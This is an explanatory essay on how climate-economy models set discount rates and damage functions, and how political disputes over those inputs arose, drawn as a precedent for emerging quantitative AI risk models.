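# Bargaining over discount rates and damage functions in climate models as a precedent for AI risk models

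## What climate-economy models calculate and why their inputs are fought over

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy, greenhouse gas emissions and the climate. Some versions also put a money value on the damage from warming. Economists built the first IAMs around 1990. Their best-known output is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value, in money, of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to weigh the costs and benefits of rules on car emissions, energy efficiency and oil and gas production.

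Economists disagree about the social cost of carbon. Moore and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model on the published estimates, adjusted it toward the methods that experts consider soundest, and got a mean of $284 a ton, with a 5–95 percent range of $32 to $874. Better science would narrow that range but probably never eliminate it, because part of the spread comes from inputs that no measurement can settle. Researchers have recently begun building comparable models of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The long, well-documented history of climate models shows what can happen to such estimates once money and obligations depend on them.

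### From one extra ton to a price

A US executive order requires federal agencies to weigh the costs of a planned rule against its benefits. When a rule cuts carbon dioxide emissions, much of the benefit is avoided harm, and somebody has to put a price on it. Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton (2011), who all took part in the government's first effort to do this consistently, describe how it was done in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings*.

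The analyst starts by feeding the model a path of population, economic output and emissions, which in the US exercise ran to the year 2300. The model turns emissions into concentrations of gas in the air, concentrations into temperatures, and temperatures into lost consumption. The analyst then adds one unit of carbon dioxide to the emissions of a single year, say 2010, changes nothing else and runs the model again. Temperatures come out a hair higher. The gap in consumption between the two runs, year by year, is the damage from the extra emission. Because carbon dioxide lingers in the atmosphere, that damage stretches over many decades, and the last step reduces the whole stream to one present value:

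SCC = Σ (Cₜ − C′ₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Cₜ is consumption t years after the emission in the original run, C′ₜ is consumption in the run with the extra ton, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate used to reduce future costs and benefits to their value today. For example, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today at a discount rate of 3 percent and 76 cents at 5 percent.

Three models supplied the first US estimates. William Nordhaus first presented DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy) in 1990. Chris Hope developed PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) in 1991 for European decision-makers. Richard Tol developed FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation, and Distribution) in the early 1990s, originally to study international transfers of capital. All three are small. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) goes through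 the 2016 version of DICE equation by equation. That version tracks only six quantities, in five-year steps: the world's capital stock, the carbon in the air, in the upper ocean and in the deep ocean, and the temperatures of the air and the ocean. For each step, the computer calculates how much the world should consume and what share of its emissions it should prevent to maximize total welfare over time.

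The US working group ran each model with five projections of population, income and emissions and with three discount rates. The table gives the mean results that Greenstone and colleagues report for one of those projections, in 2007 dollars per ton emitted in 2010.

| Model | 5% discount rate | 3% discount rate | 2.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 10.8 | 35.8 | 54.2 |
| PAGE | 8.3 | 39.5 | 65.5 |
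| FUND | −1.3 | 8.2 | 19.3 |

Population, income and emissions are the same in every cell. Halving the discount rate multiplies the DICE figure by five and the PAGE figure by nearly eight. Swapping DICE for FUND at a 3 percent discount rate cuts the cost by more than three-quarters, largely because FUND's damage function, the equation that converts a temperature rise into an economic loss, shows a net gain from warming of up to about 3 °C. The group averaged the results across models and projections but published a separate value for each discount rate, because it found no consensus on the right one. Greenstone and colleagues defend the exercise but concede that the answers depend on assumptions nobody can readily check.

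### Models with damages and models with a target

The IAM Consortium, the modelers' association, classes models like these three as cost-benefit IAMs. These models include climate damages in the calculation, so an analyst can weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the harm the cuts prevent.

Process-based IAMs describe energy systems, land use and technologies in far more detail, but most of them contain no climate damages. The analyst typically sets a limit, such as 1.5 °C of warming or a fixed carbon budget, and the model calculates the cheapest way to stay within it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, relies on these models for its emission pathways. Céline Guivarch, who works on climate damages and mitigation, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) that without damages "a big part of the picture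 is not being captured".

A process-based model still depends on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, but governments make that judgement when they agree on a temperature limit, and the modeler takes the limit as given. The remaining questions are who cuts emissions, when, and how. Disputes over these models therefore tend to be about matters such as the future cost of a technology, how fast industry can deploy it, or whether the world can count on capturing carbon and storing it underground.

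### Value inputs and factual inputs

Some of the inputs are factual, meaning that evidence could in principle settle them, even if that evidence is missing now. The standard example is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the IPCC put the likely range at 2 to 4.5 °C. Research has since narrowed the range, which Cai gives as 2.5 to 4 °C by 2021.

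Measurement alone cannot settle whether a dollar lost in a poor country should count for more than a dollar lost in a rich one. This is a value input, meaning that it rests on an ethical or political choice. The US working group counted the two dollars equally, as economists from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who took part explained in Resources. Whether to count harm outside the United States is also a value input. A student commentary from Temple Law points out that cost-benefit analysis cannot determine where a society ends, yet the official method treated the question as a technical setting. The first Trump administration counted only domestic harm, and that change alone cut the estimate by roughly 70 to 90 percent.

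In *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) sort the value inputs by what they weigh: the future against the present, rich against poor, bad outcomes against likely ones, and things without a market price (above all human lives) against money. They also examined how 515 studies with original estimates handle these choices. More than half of the studies from 2015 to 2025 use a single discount rate, so readers cannot see how much the result depends on that choice.

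Many inputs combine facts with value judgments. Nordhaus, for example, argued for taking the discount rate from market returns. Anyone can look up the return on a government bond, but the claim that today's return on savings should determine how much people now alive give up for their descendants is a value judgment that bond data can't support.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government also mixed factual and ethical judgments in its rate for discounting future welfare. Stern held that the welfare of future people matters as much as our own, and discounted it only for the chance that those people will never exist. The review set this rate at 0.1 percent a year, which Zito Guerriero and colleagues calculate is equivalent to a 9.5 percent risk of human extinction within a century. If the risk is one in six, as the philosopher Toby Ord estimates, the rate is about 0.18 percent.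 The probability of extinction is a factual matter, even though the evidence is poor, but treating it as the only reason to discount future welfare is an ethical position.

Gaps in the data also force modelers to choose between making a rough guess about a harm and leaving it out. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) acknowledges that the agency's estimates omit many kinds of harm and so implicitly value them at zero. Nobody believes zero is the right figure for, say, wars that warming makes more likely, but research on them is thin.

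People also fight over empirical inputs, such as the rate of technological progress. Faster progress implies a richer future, which raises the discount rate under the usual formula, and it may also imply lower emissions. Both effects reduce the social cost of carbon. Zito Guerriero and colleagues observe that debates about technology are often politicized for this reason, even though the disagreement is about what will happen, not about values.

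### Why the dispute settles on the inputs

US emission standards for cars and light trucks of model years 2012 to 2016 show how the value assigned to carbon can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The EPA estimated that the standards would cost about $346 billion in technology and bring about $278 billion in social benefits other than lower carbon dioxide emissions, a net loss of $68 billion. Adding the carbon benefit at the central official value, $177 billion, turned the loss into a gain of $108 billion. This comparison, by Greenstone and colleagues, leaves out drivers' fuel savings, which the agencies put at more than $1.5 trillion. With those savings included, the benefits far exceed the costs. Without them, a carbon value about 60 percent lower would have erased the gain, and raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent lowers the value by more than that.

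A carmaker that objects to such a rule can do little to dispute the arithmetic, since anyone with the model can rerun it and get the same answer, but it can argue that 5 percent is the proper discount rate. When a result decides who must pay or act, parties who cannot change it directly have reason to contest its inputs. They have the most reason to contest inputs that evidence cannot settle, or cannot settle yet, because no one can show that they are wrong.

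American think tanks on both sides have attacked the inputs behind values they oppose. When the first Trump administration issued an interim value as low as $1 a ton, the Institute for Policy Integrity criticized its 7 percent discount rate and domestic-only scope. It calculated that together these hid about 98 percent of the expected damage. Among opponents of high values, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Elephant in the elevator* objects to the emission projections, the climate sensitivity and the time horizon, and the Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon* objects to the foundations of a newer damage model. These objections don't prove bad faith, because a person may sincerely think 7 percent is correct and also gain from it, and the published arguments would look the same whether or not the belief was sincere.

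The economist Robert Pindyck argues that an integrated assessment model "allows the modeler to obtain almost any desired result", and proposed replacing the models with the pooled opinions of experts. Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, disagree. They argue that regulators need an estimate of the social cost of carbon, and that an agency that declines to choose one has in effect chosen zero. They recommend a regular, transparent process with as little political influence as possible. But the official value has since changed with each administration, from $42 a ton under Obama to $7 or less under Trump and then $190 under Biden. Kemp and Van Doren (2025) trace much of the swing to the discount rate.

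### How politics reaches an input

Political influence can take different forms, though people loosely call all of them bargaining. In open bargaining, recognized participants negotiate over a number or a text, and all of them know they are negotiating. Governments do this when they approve the short version of each IPCC report, the Summary for Policymakers, line by line.

The US carbon value swung because officials chose its inputs under political direction. Between 2017 and 2020, EPA used values consistent with a presidential order and had no counterparty to bargain with. The working group of 2009 and 2010 is harder to classify. Several agencies and White House offices spent a year on it and probably made some concessions to one another, but the participants' published account describes literature reviews and equal weights rather than trades.

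Authors may also anticipate objections and adjust before anyone asks. This is the hardest form to document because it produces no minutes or orders, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews. For *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary*, Beck (2017) interviewed developers of cost-benefit models, who knew that interest groups might use or misuse their work. One called the field a "rough sport". Another thought political pressure was one reason younger researchers avoid controversial questions and write narrow technical papers on established models, which can create a "fake consensus". Beck also heard that journals seldom publish results far from the norm, even when nobody has shown them to be wrong. But one modeler complained that outsiders suspect political motives whenever a model omits some kind of damage, when the usual reason is a lack of research.

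*Navigating the political* (van Beek, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) examines process-based modeling around the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming. It describes a continuous readjustment between modelers and the policy community, which it calls "political calibration". Modelers who wanted to stay relevant had to balance exploring a wider range of options against avoiding what policymakers might find too sensitive. These models do not produce a social cost of carbon, so modelers evidently face this pressure even without such a figure to dispute.

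### The comparison with AI

A quantitative AI risk model estimates the probability and size of harm from AI systems by breaking the path to harm into steps. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the share of attacks that succeed and the damage per successful attack. Data on most of these are scarce, so experts supply estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the output in a form such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum. Regulators or developers could then compare the result with a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk at which a rule requires some action. A company whose system lands above the threshold might have to delay its release or pay for safeguards. It would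 then have the same reason as the carmaker to scrutinize the inputs, and the scarcity of data would make many of them easy to dispute. This is an inference from the climate case, where decades of official documents, court rulings and interviews record how people fought over the inputs. AI risk models are too new to have a comparable record.

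## The discount rate

Discounting is the reverse of compound interest. At an annual discount rate r, one million dollars of damage t years from now is worth 1,000,000 / (1 + r)ᵗ dollars today. Over a century, the divisor is about 19 at a rate of 3 percent and about 868 at 7 percent.

| Present value of $1 million of damage | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 30 years | $552,000 | $412,000 | $231,000 | $131,000 |
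| In 100 years | $138,000 | $52,000 | $7,600 | $1,150 |
| In 200 years | $19,100 | $2,700 | $58 | $1.33 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7 percent to 2 percent multiplies the present value of a future benefit by about 4 if the benefit arrives in 30 years, by 120 if it arrives in a century, and by more than 14,000 if it arrives in two centuries.

Much of the harm from carbon dioxide comes long after it is emitted. In an example from the National Academies' *Discounting Module* (2017), part of a review of the US carbon estimate, the yearly damage from a ton emitted in 2015 grows from about 10 cents at first to more than $100 in 2295. That $100 counts for about 10 cents today at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, and about a hundredth of a cent at 5 percent. The rate also determines how far ahead an analyst has to look. At 5 percent most of the discounted damage falls before 2150, while at 2.5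 percent even a 300-year model run may miss a significant part of it.

### The Ramsey formula

Most arguments about the right rate use a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is a discount on welfare itself. If ρ is 1 percent, a given amount of suffering counts for about 1 percent less with each year of delay, even if the people who suffer then are as well off as people now. After a century, it counts 37 percent as much as it would today.

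The other term, ηg, is included because future people will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as consumption rises. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes C is proportional to C^(−η). If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. So when consumption grows by g percent a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about ηg percent a year.

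At 2 percent growth, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as people today. An extra dollar will then do about one-seventh as much good if η is 1, and about one-fiftieth as much if η is 2. This discount applies even if ρ is zero and everybody's welfare counts equally.

Only g is a factual input, since anyone can measure growth after it has happened. The National Academies point out that nobody can observe the other two, which require an ethical judgment. Economists can estimate η from how people save or insure themselves, but they first have to decide that private behavior is a proper guide to public policy. The estimates also vary depending on whether η describes dislike of risk, of inequality between generations or of inequality among people alive today.

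The formula also ties the discount rate to the rest of the model. A modeler who assumes rapid growth when projecting emissions should assume the same growth when discounting. If people became poorer over time, g would be negative, and with a low enough ρ a dollar of future damage would count for more than a dollar of damage today.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these parameters followed Stern's 2006 review, which Nordhaus criticized in 2007. The National Academies list the values below for the two economists, except for the present value of a million dollars of damage in 100 years, which is added here.

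| | ρ | η | g | r | $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $7,600 |

Stern concluded that governments should cut emissions deeply and at once, while Nordhaus recommended modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. Much of that disagreement came from the discount rate. Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues point out in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (2019) that limiting warming to 2 °C or less is typically optimal in Nordhaus's DICE model only at very low discount rates, such as Stern's.

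Disagreement over ρ, or how much less future people matter than we do, accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from η and g. The economist Partha Dasgupta shared Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent but preferred an η between 2 and 4. Combined with Stern's growth forecast, those values give a discount rate between 2.7 and 5.3 percent. Someone who weighs the generations almost equally can therefore discount more heavily than Nordhaus if they put enough weight on future people being richer.

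### Reading the rate from markets or deriving it from ethics

Nordhaus argues for taking the discount rate from market returns because money spent on preventing climate damage could be invested elsewhere. At 5 percent, $7,600 invested today grows to a million dollars in a century. Suppose a government spends $20,000 today to prevent a million dollars of damage in a hundred years. If it had invested that sum at 5 percent, future people would have had $2.6 million, enough to cover the damage and keep more than half. On this view, a low discount rate makes future people poorer because it directs money to climate projects that return less than the alternatives.

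A government that decides against a $20,000 climate project doesn't normally put the $20,000 in a fund for the people of the next century, and if it did, it couldn't bind its successors to leave the money alone. The comparison shows that future people could be compensated for the damage, but that doesn't help them unless they actually are.

Markets do not supply a single rate either. US guidance long used both 7 percent, the pre-tax return on private capital, and 3 percent, a rate at which consumers trade present for future spending. Both rates come from market data, but a sum due in 100 years has a present value 45 times higher at 3 percent than at 7 percent. Few markets extend that far, and the longest US Treasury bonds mature in 30 years.

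Those who derive the rate from ethics point out that people not yet born cannot save, lend or borrow. Market returns reflect what living people want for themselves and perhaps for their children. They argue that if a policy will mainly affect people who have no part in those transactions, the government should ask what it owes them. Many who take this view set ρ at or near zero, as Stern did.

Dasgupta made probably the best objection to Stern's version of this, that the same ethics has absurd consequences elsewhere. Suppose an economy's capital always earns 4 percent and all its growth comes from saving. If ρ is 0.1 percent and η is 1, the Ramsey formula makes the ideal growth rate (4 − 0.1) / 1 = 3.9 percent a year. To grow that fast, the economy has to reinvest 3.9 / 4 of its income, or 97.5 percent. Hardly anybody thinks that people today should live on a fortieth of what they produce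 so that their richer descendants can have more.

The example leaves out technical progress, which raises incomes without extra saving and makes the implied sacrifice much smaller. Raising η to 2 halves the required saving rate, but it also raises the discount rate. So the objection is stronger against an η of 1 than against a ρ near zero. Nordhaus objected on more political grounds that Stern was imposing one ethical view on a world that had never agreed to it.

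### Why an uncertain rate falls with time

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about future discount rates is a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future. An analyst who doesn't know the right rate should calculate the present value at each possible rate and then average the results, rather than average the rates first, which gives a different answer.

The National Academies illustrate this with a discount rate that is either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal probability. With continuous compounding, a million dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about $368,000 today at 1 percent and $900 at 7 percent, for an average of about $184,000. Discounting at 4 percent, the average of the two rates, would give only $18,000. The single rate that gives $184,000 is 1.69 percent. This equivalent rate is 3.96 percent for damage one year away and 1.17 percent for damage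 400 years away. It falls over longer periods because the value at 7 percent shrinks to almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case.

The result depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If each year's rate were an independent draw, high and low years would largely cancel out and the equivalent rate would stay constant.

Weitzman then applied the method to opinions. He asked more than 2,000 economists for the right rate for climate policy, got answers from −3 to 27 percent, and averaged the resulting discount factors, weighting each reply equally. This step is more doubtful, as Drupp, Freeman and colleagues note in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), because the proper weights depend on why people disagree. If they are forecasting growth or interest rates, some will turn out to be more accurate than others, and averaging is a sensible way to handle not knowing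 which. If they disagree about ethics, later events won't show who was right, and the average is a political compromise.

Averaging present values is also a lopsided compromise, because it favors low rates. Suppose nine economists favor 7 percent and one favors 1 percent. The average of their rates is 6.4 percent, but averaging the present values those rates give for a benefit a century away produces an effective rate of 3.3 percent. A participant who wanted a low rate and knew that officials would combine the answers this way would have good reason to name a lower rate than they believed in.

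### How far specialists agree

Weitzman had surveyed economists in general, but Drupp and colleagues surveyed only people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals between 2000 and early 2014. They wrote to 627 people, and 185 answered with numbers. The questionnaire asked for each term of the Ramsey formula, a recommended long-term rate, and the lowest and highest rates that the respondent would be comfortable recommending. Drupp and colleagues told respondents to assume that benefits were already adjusted for risk, so that the rates would not reflect project risk.

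The median recommendation was 2 percent and the mean 2.3 percent, with answers from 0 to 10 percent. For ρ alone, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5 percent and the highest 8 percent. Respondents agreed more on which rates were acceptable than on which rate to recommend, and 77 percent of them would accept a rate of 2 percent. Stern's 1.4 percent was acceptable to 58 percent of respondents, and Nordhaus's long-term rate, which Drupp and colleagues put at 4.5 percent, was acceptable to 31 percent of respondents.

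Specialists, at least, seem able to compromise on a rate near 2 percent, and they would not have to agree on the reasons for it. Only 36 respondents recommended the rate that the Ramsey formula gives with their own parameters. Some chose a lower rate because they worried about uncertain growth or the growing scarcity of natural goods, and others chose a higher one because public money has other profitable uses. Most thought that both ethics and market returns should count.

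In the same survey, 92 percent of respondents said they would be comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1 and 3 percent. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because each of them would accept some rate in that range but not necessarily every rate in it. The range is also wide in money terms, since a million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $370,000 today at 1 percent and $52,000 at 3 percent.

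The respondents also had nothing to gain or lose from the answer. A government that would have to pay for emission cuts can find reputable economists who support almost any rate between 0 and 10 percent, and we can't tell from the survey whether that government would accept the median. Even without such stakes, respondents based in Europe recommended 1.9 percent on average and those based elsewhere 2.6 percent. At the lower rate, damage a century away has about twice the present value.

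### The rate in models with a temperature limit

Governments that agree on a temperature limit can avoid pricing the damage from warming, but the discount rate still affects when they are advised to act. A process-based model minimizes the discounted cost of staying within a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world may emit over a period. At a high rate, an expensive emissions cut in 2080 adds little to that cost, so waiting is cheaper. In the simplest version of the calculation, the carbon price rises every year at the discount rate, so a high rate means a low price now and a very high one later.

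Waiting becomes even more attractive if the model includes ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The world can then exceed its budget for some decades and remove the excess later, which modelers call overshoot. Emmerling and colleagues tested how much this depends on the discount rate. They ran WITCH, one of the models behind the IPCC's pathways, with seven carbon budgets, eight discount rates from 1 to 8 percent and three assumptions about carbon removal. These are their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tons, with two removal methods available: burning plant material and storing the carbon, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air.

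| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per ton | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per ton | $1,093 | $289 |
| Overshoot, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year of net-zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |

At the higher rate, emissions overshoot the carbon budget by about 300 billion tons more carbon dioxide, which later generations would have to remove. An early net-zero date is not always a sign of early effort. Net zero arrives seven years later at the lower rate because deep early cuts leave more of the budget for later, so emissions can decline more gently and never have to fall as far below zero.

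The discount rate also affects how the cost of climate policy is divided between generations. At 5 percent, people living in the last decades of the century pay about four times as much as people living now, relative to the size of the economy. At 2 to 3 percent, the two groups pay roughly equal shares.

How much the discount rate matters depends on whether large-scale carbon removal will work, which is a factual question. Each extra percentage point on the rate adds nearly 12 percentage points of overshoot if both removal methods are available, but fewer than two if neither is. A high rate and optimism about future technology thus reinforce each other, and a government that wanted to postpone cuts could argue for either.

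Models of this type usually use a discount rate of 5 or 6 percent, in line with market interest rates. That has some justification if the aim is to predict what private investors will do, since they face market rates. But the rate also determines how the model divides the effort between generations, and Emmerling and colleagues argue that a lower rate is appropriate for that purpose. They found almost no mention of the choice of rate in the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C. By then, economists had argued for more than a decade about the discount rate in cost-benefit models, but the rate in the models that produced the IPCC's pathways had drawn little attention.

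### Britain's change in 2026

The British Treasury changed its discount rate in 2026 after commissioning an outside review. The headline rate in its Green Book, the manual that public bodies use to appraise spending and regulation, had been 3.5 percent since 2003. That was the sum of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (with η set at 1) and 1 percent for catastrophic risk.

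Ministers had promised to make the Green Book fairer to regions outside London and to long-term investment, so in December 2025 they appointed Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, two of the four economists who conducted the Drupp survey, to review the discount rate. Freeman and Groom had full authority over the text of their review, but the Treasury could reject their advice. They ran an open survey, met academic panels and officials from across the public sector, and showed the Treasury their interim findings.

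In the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept ρ at 0.5 percent. They cut expected growth from 2 to 1.5 percent because the old figure described 1949 to 1999. They raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of a rare economic disaster, which makes it more valuable to provide for the future. This gave 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent. They settled on 2 percent after comparing this result with their survey, other countries' guidance and the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, which was slightly over 2 percent. They then raised the rate from 2 to 3 percent because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy.

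Ministers hoped for a lower rate, but the published steps are some evidence that the reviewers didn't shape their advice to please them. The largest change to the old formula was a growth estimate that anyone can check against the data, and the higher η pushed the rate up. The reviewers also advised against separate discount rates for health and the environment. But the timing made their task easier, because market yields and the welfare calculation both gave about 2 percent. In the preceding years the two had been far apart, and reviewers would have had to choose between them.

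Freeman and Groom also recommended lower rates for effects more than 30 years away, and a single official rate for each time horizon and type of risk, with no alternatives. A single rate prevents departments from choosing whichever rate favors their project, but it also makes it harder to see how much a result depends on the rate. For projects that affect later generations, they wanted departments to also report the undiscounted net benefits over time, so that fairness could be discussed separately.

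The Treasury announced the cut to 3 percent in early September, saying it would give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing" (Preetika Parashuraman, Reuters). The finance minister, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

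Britain had agreed to pay Mauritius under a 99-year treaty over the Chagos Islands. UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) records an opposition Conservative member asking on September 10, within days of the announcement, how the new rate affected the total cost. The government replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed. Discounted at a constant rate, £101 million a year for 99 years is worth about £2.8 billion at 3.5 percent and £3.2 billion at 3 percent.

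## The damage function

Before a model can discount future losses it has to estimate them, and it does this with the damage function. In DICE the function is a single line of algebra, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, call "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics". The 2023 version is:

D = 0.003467 × T²

T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius, and D is the share of world output lost in a given year. Because T is squared, doubling the warming quadruples the loss, from 1.4 percent of output at 2 °C to 5.5 percent at 4 °C. At 6 °C the loss is 12.5 percent. The 2016 version was also quadratic, and Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new coefficient as larger "by a factor of almost two".

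The two economists built the coefficient from an estimate of losses at 3 °C of warming. Published studies gave a loss of 1.62 percent, up from 1.22 percent in the previous version. They added 1 percent based on research on tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes permanently. They then chose a round 0.5 percent as a "judgmental adjustment" for other harms, which nobody had measured reliably. Dividing the total, 3.12 percent, by 3² gives 0.003467. The coefficient has four significant figures, although about a sixth of it comes from the judgmental adjustment.

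### Curves that agree until the data run out

According to the DICE equation, it would take 12 °C of warming to halve world output. Weitzman doubted that damage would rise so slowly, and in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* he asked how far a conventional quadratic function might mislead economists about catastrophic warming. His alternative adds a term with a high exponent, which, as Cai explains, raises the loss of output at 6 °C to 50 percent.

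A simplified version shows the effect of such a term. Add a multiple of T⁷ to the DICE equation, and choose the multiple so that the loss at 6 °C is 50 percent:

D = 0.003467 × T² + 0.00000134 × T⁷

| Warming | DICE-2023 | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 2 °C | 1.39% | 1.40% |
| 3 °C | 3.12% | 3.41% |
| 4 °C | 5.55% | 7.74% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 50% |

All the economic data come from a world that has warmed by less than 2 °C, and in that range the two curves differ by less than 0.02 percent of output. An ordinary recession changes output by far more than that, so no statistical test could tell the curves apart. Choosing between them therefore depends on a judgement about a much hotter world. The damage function is still mostly a factual input, but settling its upper end would require observing several degrees of warming, which the policy is meant to prevent.

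Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on their equation, which they calibrated only for warming of 1 to 4 °C. They consider this range sufficient because temperatures in their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. But the US estimates of the social cost of carbon ran to 2300, and a low discount rate gives substantial weight to damages in the later centuries.

### Adding up, looking back and pooling

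Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, lists several ways to estimate damage. One is enumeration, in which researchers estimate the harm in each sector, such as lost crops, flooded land and extra deaths, convert each harm into money, and add up the results. To convert deaths into money, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the money value given to preventing one expected death. Anyone can see what went into the total, but a harm nobody has studied counts as zero, and a simple sum misses the effects of one sector on another.

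Economy-wide models can include some of those effects. For example, OECD's *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up* (2026) lets workers move and trade shift as the climate changes. This spreads losses more evenly between regions, but it also raises housing costs where workers arrive and can lower wages in the places they leave.

Statistical studies instead use past weather, comparing a country or region's output in hotter years with its own output in cooler ones. The researcher doesn't have to list every kind of harm, since anything that reduces measured output shows up in the data. But the method can overstate the damage from a lasting change in climate, because farmers who lose a harvest to one bad summer might change crops if every summer were like it. It can also understate the damage, because past weather contains no example of a collapsing ice sheet, and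 the extinction of a species barely registers in economic output.

The meta-analysis *Methodology Matters* (Howard and Sterner, 2026) pools 105 estimates from 38 studies and fits a curve with separate terms for two disputed kinds of harm, catastrophes and lasting damage to economic growth. Its damage estimate for 3 °C of warming depends heavily on which of these terms the user includes.

| Loss at 3 °C | Without harm to growth | With harm to growth |
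|---|---|---|
| Without catastrophes | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| With catastrophes | 12.5% | 18.5% |

Catastrophes add the most to the estimated loss, and their effect is the least certain. They raise the loss by 9.2 percentage points, but the standard error is 9.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or one twice as large. To get a single figure, Howard and Sterner multiplied each of the two disputed terms by the probability that it belongs in the model. They took these probabilities, both about 60 percent, from Moore and colleagues. The result is a loss of 12.6 percent, or 7.1 percent if only tipping points count as catastrophes.

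Barrage and Nordhaus also pooled studies to get their 1.62 percent. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) points out that Nordhaus used two meta-analyses with vastly different policy implications in his Nobel Prize paper. Howard and Sterner attribute the gap between their results and the DICE figure to how each team searched for, selected and weighted studies, and to Howard and Sterner's decision to adjust for differences in method. Meta-analysis therefore still depends on modelers' judgement, although it requires them to write down the rules they used. Howard works for the Institute for Policy Integrity, which criticized the first Trump administration's carbon values, but that is no reason to dismiss the work.

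### Harm to output and harm to growth

Much of the disagreement among statistical studies is about how long the damage lasts. Suppose bad weather costs an economy 1 percent of its output every year for 75 years.

If the economy recovers fully within a year, each loss disappears before the next one arrives. After 75 years output is 1 percent lower than it would have been, which economists call a level effect. If the economy resumes growing from the lower base without catching up, the losses compound. Output after 75 years is then 53 percent lower than it would have been (0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47), which is a growth effect. If each loss lasts ten years and then fades, about ten losses are in effect at any time, and output is roughly 10 percent lower.

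The first year looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to follow the economy for years after each shock and separate slow recovery from the effects of other events, such as wars, elections and changes in the oil price.

Studies disagree even about the basic form of the relationship between temperature and economic growth. Some assume that growth depends on temperature itself, so a country that warms and then stays warm grows more slowly forever. Others assume that growth depends on the change in temperature, so warming slows growth only while it continues. Tol argues that the first assumption is inconsistent with climate research, while the second is consistent in principle.

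### Pindyck's charge and the replies

In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) called the models' descriptions of climate impacts "completely ad hoc", with no foundation in theory or data. He argued that the models give an "illusory and misleading" impression of precision and no information about the possibility of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important influence on the social cost of carbon.

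People with quite different aims have taken up this critique. The Institute for Energy Research, an American free-market group, used it to argue that the economists behind federal climate policy have to "make up" the link between temperature and lost output. But Pindyck's point about catastrophes suggests that the official carbon values could be far too low, which is not the conclusion that opponents of those values want.

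Barrage and Nordhaus accept that reliable long-run estimates have proven extremely difficult to produce, but consider them "indispensable for making sensible decisions". As Metcalf and Stock argued about the carbon value, a government that declines to choose a figure has in effect chosen one. An unwritten figure still affects the decision, but outsiders can't check it.

The 0.5 percent adjustment in DICE shows the advantage of an explicit guess. A critic who finds it arbitrary can delete it, which lowers the loss at 3 °C to 2.62 percent and the coefficient to 0.00291. Removing a guess would be harder with the panel of experts that Pindyck proposed instead, since each expert would also need some view of the damage and might not be able to express it as an equation.

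This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness but a weaker one to the charge of false precision. Officials can quote an equation's output without the warning, and the warning does not help much if modelers routinely run the models outside the range it gives.

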